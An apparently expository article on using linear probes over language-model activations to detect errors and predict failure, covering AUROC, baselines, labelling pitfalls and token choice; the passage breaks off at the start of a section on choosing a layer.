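# Linear probes for self-evaluation and error detection in large language models: method, controls and limits

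## What a linear probe reads

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network without changing the network. In a large language model, which writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, that activity consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers use probes to test whether these numbers indicate that the answer a model has just written is wrong, that the model will fail at a question it has not yet attempted, or that an earlier step of its working contains a mistake.

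Linear probes are appealing partly because a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites cases in which stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Linear probes on the same items scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

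### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and each of the model's layers then updates that vector in turn. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, has 62 layers and uses 5,376 numbers per token (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*). An activation here means the vector for one token after one layer. A twenty-token prompt therefore gives 1,240 activations in Gemma 3 27B, and a probe usually reads one of them.

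Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's existing vector. The result is a running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

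Probes usually read the residual stream because the parts of the model exchange information through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and between token positions. Information from an early layer may reach a late one through the vector of a different token, though, so if a probe finds nothing at one token, the information may still be elsewhere in the model.

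Attention in these models is causal, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Suppose a prompt contains the question "What is the capital of Australia?", then the model's answer, "Sydney", then a line break, then a request to check the answer. The activation at the question mark can reflect the whole question but not the answer, so a probe there can at best predict whether the model will answer correctly. The activation at the line break directly after "Sydney", the post-answer newline, can reflect both the question and the answer but not the request, so a signal there cannot be a reaction to being asked to check. Kumaran and colleagues read activations at this token for that reason.

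### From an activation to a probability

The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list with one weight per number in h, and b is a constant called the bias. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability.

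For an example activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.4, −1) and bias b = 0.1, the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7. Adding the bias gives 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69. If the probe's task is to recognise correct answers, it gives this answer about a 69% chance of being correct. A second activation, (0.5, −1, 1.5), gets a total of −1.4 and a probability of about 0.20. For Gemma 3 27B, the same calculation has 5,376 weights.

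Researchers find w and b by fitting the formula to activations with known labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for example, applies this procedure to each option of a multiple-choice question, labeling each as right or wrong. The formula is not specific to error, so with other labels, the same procedure on the same activations could yield a probe for the text's language or topic.

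### Scoring a probe with AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a probe scores four answers. The two correct ones get 0.9 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones get 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher score in three of these pairs (all except 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

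AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks the answers. If the probe halved all four scores, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but every score would fall below 0.5, and a user with a cut-off at 0.5 would reject every answer. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether about 69% of the answers given a score of 69% are correct.

### Confidence without a probe

A probe's score means little until one knows how much the model's ordinary outputs already reveal. Three measures come up repeatedly.

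Token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it wrote. Researchers usually average it over the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their natural logarithms are −0.11 and −0.92, and the average is about −0.51. Values closer to zero mean that the wording was more predictable to the model, which is not quite a measure of whether the model represents it as true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports that OPT-6.7b, an older model, gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". These are whole-sentence probabilities, which shrink as sentences get longer. Averaging corrects for length, but rare words still lower the average.

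Verbal confidence is the rating a model outputs when asked how sure it is. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues had the model choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). They report that activations just after the answer explain a substantial part of verbal confidence that token log-probabilities do not.

The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate replies. If someone asks the model whether its answer is correct, and the logits for Yes and No are 4.0 and 2.5, the margin is 1.5. This equals log P(Yes) − log P(No), because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels. Yes is then e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as No. The margin distinguishes a strong Yes from a weak one, which the reply alone does not. This matters when a model tends to judge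 its own answers correct. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B endorsed 68% of its own wrong answers.

These measures work reasonably well on some datasets. On 7,227 trivia questions from the widely used TriviaQA dataset, the same study found that average log-probability predicted whether Gemma's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.76, and verbal confidence with 0.74. A correctness probe that reached 0.75 on those answers would look respectable on its own, but it would not be meaningfully better than either measure.

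### Where the method came from

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the approach to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a paper on image recognition that compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear probe at each of several depths in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error in naming the object fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers.

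That fall cannot come from added information about the image, because later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on. Alain and Bengio attribute it to the layers rearranging the information until a linear classifier can separate the categories. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a network, rather than how much information the network holds.

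*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studies two estimates a model can make of its own performance. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being true, when the prompt shows it the answer and asks. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it sees or produces an answer. To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, recorded which were right, and added an output to the model that predicted success from the last token of the question. In a model with 52 billion parameters, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems.

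P(IK) is more a precursor to today's probes than an example of one, because the researchers trained the entire model along with the new output. Their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not how much of that prediction could have been read from the model before this training.

Azaria and Mitchell left the model unchanged. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and recorded a model's activations as it processed each statement. They then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT-6.7b scored about 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked directly, compared with 50% for guessing. But their classifier was a network with three hidden layers, so this often-cited result did not come from a linear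 probe.

The study mostly used statements that the model had not written. On 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written, the classifier's accuracy at the last layer was 62% and its AUROC was 0.76. It ranked the statements fairly well but labelled too many of them true. A stricter cut-off, chosen using some of the statements, raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a linear probe predicts with an AUROC of 0.85 whether a model's answers are correct. Concluding from this that the model "knows" when it is wrong involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

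The most modest claim is that information about correctness is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. Good performance on examples not used to train the probe supports this, especially alongside a control task, which uses artificial labels to measure how much the probe can learn without the property under study. Decodability is easy to achieve, even without training the network. Alain and Bengio placed probes in an untrained image network with random weights, and its layers still cut the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. The network had only passed on its input in a form that suited the probe better.

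A stronger claim is that the information concerns the model's own answer or knowledge and not just the question. Models fail more often on obscure questions, so a probe that detected obscurity would predict errors quite well without detecting anything about the model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about P(IK) themselves. To address it, researchers have to hold the question fixed or show that the model's activations predict its success better than an outside estimate of difficulty. A signal about the answer may still not be about its correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined activations after the answer in Google's Gemma models. The activations varied far more with whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than with whether the answer was right (partial η², a measure of explained variation, was 0.49 against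 0.06).

A probe can recover information from a model's activations even if the model does not use that information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. Similarly, researchers train the probe after the model is trained, and the model never receives the probe's output. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

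A later claim in this sequence does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a model might use a signal of question difficulty to decide when to hedge. That signal would be decodable and in use, but it would not be about the model's own knowledge.

### Why linear, and what that leaves open

Researchers prefer linear probes mainly because a more flexible classifier might compute for itself what they want to find in the model. Imagine an activation that holds only the two numbers in a sum and the model's answer, so that 3 + 4 = 7 appears as (3, 4, 7). A flexible classifier could learn to add the first two numbers and compare the result with the third, and it would then catch every error even though nothing in the activation marks an answer as right or wrong. A linear probe cannot do this, because it only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. Any weighted sum places (3,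 4, 7) midway between (3, 4, 6) and (3, 4, 8), so no cut-off puts the right answer on one side and both wrong ones on the other. If a linear probe does succeed at such a task, the model has probably already computed the comparison.

The preference for linear probes has some experimental support. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) found that, on a part-of-speech task, linear probes were about as accurate as MLP probes but worse at learning arbitrary labels. Another reason is architectural. Elhage and colleagues describe each layer as beginning with a linear projection of the residual stream, so later layers could directly use what a linear probe can read.

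The opposing view is that a restricted probe underestimates the information present. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a poor linear result shows only that information is less accessible, not that it is absent. Recent results on correctness partly support this view. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes beat every linear baseline at every layer of three small models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success before the model answers, linear and MLP probes performed about equally under ordinary generation. Their results differed when OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, and on one task the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and the MLP probe 0.76. But when the target was the model's success rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome, long reasoning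 reduced the MLP probes' performance more, so neither kind is reliably better in all settings.

So a weak linear score does not prove that information is missing. A strong score can also mislead, because even a linear probe can fit chance patterns in its training data when it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. Success with a linear probe also does not show that the probe reads self-knowledge rather than question difficulty, because difficulty is linearly readable too. In the same study, linear probes predicted how hard questions are for humans about as well as MLP probes did.

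The fact that a linear probe can read information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues found that linear probes could predict Gemma's verdict on its own answer from the activation at the token after the newline that follows the answer. But when they scrambled the answer, restoring the original activation at that token did not bring back the model's ability to detect errors.

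## Deciding what the probe should predict and making the labels

The labels determine what a linear probe's score means. Researchers have turned the question "Does the model know it is wrong?" into at least five different labels, and an activation that predicts one of them may be useless for predicting another.

### One question, five labels

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney". Following the procedure Kumaran and colleagues used on trivia questions, a researcher shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct, Y or N. The researcher then repeats the question, the answer and the verdict, and asks for the correct answer. The model replies "Y" to the first prompt and "Canberra" to the second. Such inconsistency is not rare, since Gemma 3 27B changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just judged correct.

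| Target | Where the label comes from | Label in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Future success | An attempt the model has not yet begun | Failure, or 0.4 if 8 of 20 sampled attempts would succeed |
| Objective correctness | An external answer key | Wrong |
| Self-judgement | The model's reply when asked to check | Right |
| Error in the context | The text in the prompt | Absent from the question, present once the prompt includes "Sydney" |
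| Correctability | The model's second attempt | Correctable |

Future success and objective correctness can share a label. If the model always writes its most probable next token, it gives the same answer every time, and both labels record whether that answer is right. The two targets then differ in whether the probe reads the model before the answer, and so has to forecast, or after it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on the last token of a programming prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. When researchers sample several attempts, the label can instead be a success rate, which separates a question the model nearly always fails from one it gets right half the time.

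Self-judgement labels are easy to collect because they need no answer key, but they record only the model's opinion of its answers. Gemma answered 75.5% of the trivia questions correctly, and it judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct. The self-judgement and correctness labels therefore disagree on about 18% of questions, nearly always because Gemma judged a wrong answer to be correct.

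The two can also be combined. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) count a verdict as correct if the model accepts a program that passes its tests or rejects one that fails. The program and verdict labels are therefore opposites when the model rejects a faulty program. A developer would want the program label when choosing which programs to test, and the verdict label when deciding whether to trust the model as a reviewer.

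An error in the context is a property of the text, whoever wrote it. If the researcher replaced "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the checking prompt, the prompt would no longer contain the error, but the model's original answer would still have been wrong.

The cases for a correctability probe need to be chosen carefully. Gemma mostly kept its right answers, so across all questions a probe that recognised right answers would also seem to predict successful second attempts. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used only the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, of which about a third became right. A probe on the post-answer newline predicted which ones became right with an AUROC of 0.614. A combination of log-probability, verbal confidence and the margin between Y and N had an AUROC of 0.475, slightly below chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the probe reached 0.774, compared with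 0.568 for the combination. The Gemma result is real but weak, especially compared with the AUROC of 0.986 for a probe that predicted Gemma's Y or N from the same activations.

Labeling long reasoning attempts only by their final answers gives every failure the same label, even though failures differ in whether and when the model could still have recovered. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted two Qwen3 models from many points along their failed attempts at hard mathematics problems, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often the continuations succeeded. Some problems were out of reach from the start. Some attempts were still recoverable at every point checked, and others became unrecoverable at a particular step.

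Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe (a small transformer, not a linear probe) on the merged label, final-answer correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a passing score to 81% of the attempts that had become unrecoverable partway and 47% of those that had stayed recoverable. A second probe, trained partly on the restart success rates, scored the unrecoverable attempts lower than the recoverable ones. The two probes also differed in how they weighted steps and in their training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But both orderings came from the same layers of the same model, so neither can be taken as the model's own ranking of its failures.

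Even "the step with the error" is ambiguous, because it can mean the first step that is invalid by itself or the step after which the model no longer recovers. If a model makes a sign error and fixes it two lines later, the sign error counts under the first definition but not the second.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, provide the clearest case of two targets differing. They used 12 templates to generate 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. Each problem has a clean version and one to three corrupted versions, in which a wrong result replaces the right one at some step. This gave them 500 clean and 900 corrupted traces, 1,400 in total. Because they inserted the errors themselves, they knew every label without judging any answers.

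A problem in this style might ask for the cost of 4 boxes of 6 pens at $2 a pen. In the clean context, the first step gives 24 pens. In the corrupted context, it gives 25, and the model has to continue from there. Besides adding one, the researchers created errors by using the wrong operation or unit, multiplying by ten, or replacing a percentage p with 100 − p. For the main comparison, they put the error in the first result and kept the question and the next prompt the same in both contexts.

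The study tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of five settings. In each setting, it fitted a linear probe at every layer to separate clean from corrupted contexts. The best probes reached AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997.

Goel and colleagues then asked whether the same probe's score predicted that the error would make the final answer wrong. They counted a corrupted trace as a failure if the model got the final answer wrong there but right in the matching clean context. Among corrupted traces, the probe's AUROC for failure was 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53 in the five settings. They had also predicted that a score that stayed high over several steps would predict failure better than a single peak. Neither measure separated the failures from the other traces.

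So a high probe score for the presence of an error does little to predict whether that error will cause a wrong answer. This matters for anyone who wants to use such a probe as an alarm, but the result is narrower than it may seem, for three reasons.

Goel and colleagues tested how well a probe trained to detect corruption predicted failure. They did not report a probe trained on failure labels, so the activations may contain information about failure that this probe did not pick up. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to think so. Its probes were trained to predict whether the first digit of the model's own result was correct, and they reached 80–90% accuracy in later layers. The two results do not conflict, because the tasks differ.

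The negative class of the failure label also includes many wrong answers. The study counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the inserted error caused it, so a problem that the model gets wrong in both contexts counts as "no failure". The models solved only 23–31% of problems in the clean context, so at least 69% of corrupted traces are labelled "no failure" because the model did not solve the problem even without the error. The near-chance AUROCs therefore measure how well answers spoiled by the error can be separated from a mix of these cases and recoveries, rather than how well wrong final answers can be separated from right ones.

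Finally, the samples may be small. Goel and colleagues give no intervals for the failure AUROCs, but they describe each model's behaviour on 258 traces, which would be 86 problems in each of three conditions. If failure prediction used 86 problems, at most 27 could be failures, and a score with no predictive value could have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63 by chance. Five values so close to 0.5 make a strong relationship unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

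### What the corruption probe could be reading

A probe might reach the near-perfect detection scores by recognising the written value that differs between a problem's clean and corrupted contexts, even if the model doesn't represent that value as wrong. For example, corrupting an answer by multiplying it by ten adds a zero. If a template multiplies round prices, corrupting an answer by adding one makes it end in 1 instead of 0. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label.

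At layer 0, before any layer has processed the tokens, a probe on the last token has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. No probe could beat chance there, because both contexts end with the same prompt and so their last tokens have identical vectors. The score therefore does not establish, as they conclude, that the later signal comes from computation and not from the identity of the tokens. After one layer the AUROC rises by about 0.4, but attention could produce that rise just by carrying the written value to the last token.

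In the paper's appendix, a probe trained on layer-0 vectors averaged over the whole prompt reached about 0.91 on Qwen2.5-3B. At that layer, the average depends only on which tokens the prompt contains, so a probe could get much of the detection score from the words and digits alone.

Goel and colleagues ran two checks for simpler explanations. In the first, they put all versions of a problem in either the training set or the test set, so the probe was never tested on a variant of a problem it had trained on. AUROC changed by at most 0.003. This rules out memorised problems as the explanation, but not memorised templates, because the 12 templates still appeared in both sets.

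In the second check, Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC was 1.00 in every setting for wrong units and for answers ten times too large. Answers that were one too high were the hardest to detect, with AUROCs from 0.916 to 0.992. A probe that had learned a separate cue for each type should have done much worse. However, Goel and colleagues pooled the clean traces across these splits and do not say whether the probe met the same clean traces in training and testing. A cue that several error types share, such as a number that is unusual for its template, would also transfer to the fifth.

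One could close that gap by building the problems so that every number appears equally often as a right result and as a wrong one. The probe could not then predict correctness from the number alone and would have to use how the number relates to the rest of the problem.

### When the cut-off gives the answer away

Researchers can be certain of the label when they insert an error themselves, but when a model writes its own answer, they have to decide where the answer begins and whether it is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how both decisions can go wrong. The revised paper includes an audit of Kirin's own earlier results. It mainly studies Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times on every token.

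Kirin's goal was to predict success before the model answered. In one task, the model solved logic puzzles with the options True, False and Unknown, and was prompted to end with a line beginning "FINAL ANSWER". Kirin cut each response at that marker and gave the probe the activations from the preceding text. Earlier versions of the paper described the test as "strictly pre-answer".

In 871 (56%) of the 1,557 responses with a readable final answer, the model had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut. Typically, it concluded that "the statement is True" and then repeated this on the answer line. The probe could check a finished answer in those responses, so a test meant to measure future success was partly measuring objective correctness. In other responses the cut came too early, because the model wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER" line before it began to reason.

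The second task, grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, had a subtler fault, which was that the place where the text ended depended on the label. Kirin cut each solution at the answer marker or at the first appearance of the reference number, whichever came first, to keep the right number out of the probe's input. If the reference answer is 42, a correct solution stops where 42 first appears, while a wrong solution that never reaches 42 continues to the marker. Length features alone predicted correctness on this task with an AUROC of 0.687, and the cut-off rule may have contributed to that.

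The third problem was the token limit, since Kirin had allowed only 224 tokens per solution. On 600 further problems with four solutions each, 60.6% of all 2,400 solutions counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions with a readable answer were correct. Excluding solutions without a readable answer explains little of this gap. The original procedure marked 747 correct solutions as wrong, about four in five of those it marked wrong. A probe trained on such labels would mostly learn which solutions exceed the token limit.

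Kirin then repeated the logic test with a cut-off that did not depend on the answer. Before generating any data, Kirin decided to use the longest opening stretch in which at least 75% of training responses had not yet stated an answer, which came to 48 tokens. A text-matching program removed responses that had already stated an answer by that point, and Kirin read 20 of the remaining openings to check it. The program missed 15 responses that put the words "Final Answer" in bold, but excluding them did not weaken the result. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token log-probabilities, so the early signal was still present with the new cut-off. That signal may partly reflect question difficulty, because on a second set of puzzles, token log-probabilities and simple features of the question together predicted success about as well as the activations did.

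Models sometimes give one final answer, keep writing and then give another. Kirin's original program used the last one. Switching to the first changed only 77 of 1,745 labels and moved the probe's AUROC from 0.758 to 0.777. But the AUROC of a language model that Kirin had trained to predict correctness from the same opening text fell from 0.770 to 0.523. The test set had so few wrong answers (45 before the change) that a small relabelling turned a near tie between the two into a large lead for the probe.

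### Matching strings or asking a judge

Once the answer has been located, it has to be compared with the answer key. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a program can extract the chosen option and check it, as *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) does. Free-form answers are harder to check. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) uses exact matching on trivia questions after converting the text to lowercase and removing punctuation and articles. If the answer key contains only "Canberra", this method rejects "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory".

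A looser method, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words and the fraction of the reference's words that belong to this sequence, and researchers often accept answers that score at least 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shares one of its six words with the reference, so it scores 2 × (1/6 × 1)/(1/6 + 1), or about 0.29, and fails. If the reference is "14 March 1879", the wrong reply "14 March 1897" shares two of its three words, scores 0.67 and passes.

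Labelling errors can make a detector look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o mini's judgements of whether each answer was correct. On one set of questions, a detector based on the log-probabilities of Mistral 7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that tracks length can score well without detecting mistakes. Switching to GPT-4o mini's labels can also raise the AUROC, as it did from 0.733 to 0.789 for the same method applied to Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. None of these detectors was a linear probe, but a trained probe could be more affected because it would be both trained and tested on the faulty labels.

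A model judge is usually better, but its instructions must specify what counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards that often share the label "hallucination". An answer fails reference faithfulness if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. It fails factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is false. If the reference is just "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, which lies inland" fails reference faithfulness but passes factual correctness.

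Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness and a second person label 300 of them. The two people's labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-5.4 judged 300 answers by Mistral 7B with a faithfulness prompt, its kappa with the human labels was only 0.02, and it rejected 144 answers that the person had accepted. With a prompt that asked for factual correctness, its kappa was 0.62, and it rejected 40 such answers.

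Even a capable judge needs a clear standard. GPT-5.4 was among the strongest models tested but had the worst results under the faithfulness prompt, though Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well with both prompts. The better prompt did not help every weak judge. With it, Llama 3 8B missed 117 of Mistral's wrong answers, up from 43. ROUGE-L stayed below 0.5 even with its cut-off tuned to the human labels, and the best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3.

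Switching between two competent judges that apply the same standard affects results much less than using a bad standard. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) replaced test labels from GPT-5 mini with labels from Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the detectors' AUROC fell by 0.013 to 0.024 on average. That drop is still as large as many claimed improvements of one detector over another.

Label quality can also vary between targets within a study. Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o to score both of Gemma's answers. GPT-4o's labels agreed with string matching for 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second answers, which tended to be long and hedged. The correctability result depends on the second answers, whose labels are less certain.

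Refusals need their own labelling rule. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, whereas *CHORD* (2026) puts refusals in the same class as correct answers. The first rule trains a detector to flag replies such as "I don't know", which suits a system that must deliver answers. The second trains it to let them through, which suits a system that must avoid confident errors. If the model refuses often, AUROCs obtained under the two rules are not comparable.

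### Choices to fix before extracting activations

Most of these faults take little effort to prevent, but they are hard to notice afterwards because a probe trained on bad labels still gets a respectable score. Faulty labels can even make a probe appear to detect a signal that doesn't exist.

The definition of the target should name the outcome, the cases it covers and the last token the probe may use. For example, a probe could read the post-answer newline to predict whether the second answer is right, among cases where the model changed a wrong first answer. "Whether the model knows it is wrong" is too vague to test. The rule for choosing the last token must not use the reference answer. If the probe is meant to forecast, someone should also read a sample of the texts up to that token to confirm that they don't yet contain an answer.

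The plan should also include the generation settings, because the token limit and the number of samples per question affect the labels. A short trial run shows how many responses reach the limit. The plan should also cover how to handle refusals, unreadable answers and responses that give two answers. In Kirin's logic task, for example, activations predicted with an AUROC of 0.713 which responses would lack a readable answer, so counting those responses as wrong would have mixed a formatting signal into the correctness score.

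Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating whether the target is faithfulness or factual correctness, writing the judge's prompt to match, and checking the judge against a small set of human labels. The annotators have to apply the intended standard, because two annotators can agree perfectly while both applying the wrong one.

It also helps to set a minimum number of errors in the test set. Kirin required 30 wrong answers, but the first corrected GSM8K test had only 21 because the model was right so often. Kirin then ran a new test on 2,000 problems, which yielded 85 wrong answers. Researchers should also save the exact tokens the model generates, so that they can relabel the same responses if a rule proves faulty. The token-limit error in Kirin's study was discovered in a rerun that saved the tokens.

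## Choosing the token and layer, and using control positions

After choosing a target and labels, a researcher still has to decide which activation the probe should read. It makes sense to choose the token first, because its position in the text limits what the activation can reflect.

### One prompt, token by token

In Kumaran and colleagues' verification prompt, the running example reads "Question: What is the capital of Australia?", then "Your answer: Sydney", then a line break and the request to verify the answer.

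| Token | Text it can reflect | What a probe could read there |
|---|---|---|
| Third question token, "the" | "What is the" | How the question opens |
| Last question token, "?" | The whole question | How likely the model is to succeed |
| Last answer token, "Sydney" | Question and answer | The answer itself, and any evaluation of it |
| Post-answer newline | Question and answer | Any evaluation of the answer, with less of the answer mixed in |
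| Last prompt token, ":" | Everything, including the request to verify | The verdict the model is about to write |

Each token can use information from the tokens before it, so a signal tends to spread towards the end of the prompt. A high score at a late token therefore does not show where in the text the signal arose.

A probe on the last answer token could learn that answers ending in certain words are often wrong, because the token's embedding identifies the word (e.g. "Sydney") before any layer has processed it. The newline after the answer has the same embedding every time, so any information about the answer has to reach it through attention. Probing the newline reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since attention could also carry the identity of the last word. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* leaves the last answer token out of most of its analyses because of this problem.

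These activations also come from a second reading of the answer. They would match the activations from the original generation only if all the preceding text were the same, but here it differs because the original prompt put instructions about confidence before the question. The probe therefore measures how the model processes an answer labelled as its own, which may differ from its state when it wrote that answer.

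The last token of a response may be an end-of-message marker or a full stop. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes both before taking the last token, so that the probe reads the final token of a number or a name. Some tokenizers also merge a full stop with the line break after it, which leaves no separate newline to probe. Printing the selected token for a sample of prompts reveals both problems.

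### Exact answer tokens

When the model writes a sentence or a paragraph, the last token may be far from the words that matter. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked for the exact answer tokens, whereas earlier studies had usually read the last token of the prompt or response, or averaged over tokens. The exact answer tokens are those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford". The study used a language model to extract them from each response.

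They trained linear probes for correctness at several tokens, choosing the layer for each token on validation data. The last exact answer token gave the best results:

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last generated token | Exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
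| Llama 3 8B Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The gain over the last generated token ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. The token directly after the answer did about as well as the last exact answer token, which fits the later use of the post-answer newline.

On TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76 and beat the probe at the end of the finished response. Across nearly all their models and datasets, Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong right after the prompt, declined as the response went on, and peaked at the exact answer. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. That ability could also account for part of the 0.85 at the exact answer token.

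Measures that need no probe also improve at these tokens. On Mistral's TriviaQA answers, the lowest logit in the response predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.63, but the lowest logit within the exact answer reached 0.75. The baseline for a probe that reads the exact answer should be 0.75, because a comparison with 0.63 would include the gain from using a better token.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens avoids having to locate the answer, but it can weaken the signal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated a direction from the last token of each text and compared scoring only that token with taking the mean or maximum score over all tokens. Scoring only the last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But because the direction was fitted on last tokens, the result mainly shows that a direction fitted at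 one token transfers poorly to others. A probe trained on averaged activations might do better.

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier larger than a linear probe, then retrained it with different spans of tokens removed from its input. Removing the answer tokens hurt performance most and removing the question tokens hardly affected it, so the paper concludes that the signal concentrates on the answer. But without the answer tokens, AUROC fell by only 0.013 to 0.032 in the cases the paper singles out, and it stayed above 0.8 throughout. Removing the question tokens has little effect because the answer tokens can carry information from the question. The small drop without the answer tokens is more surprising, and it suggests that much of what the classifier used was available without reading the answer.

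### Choosing a layer

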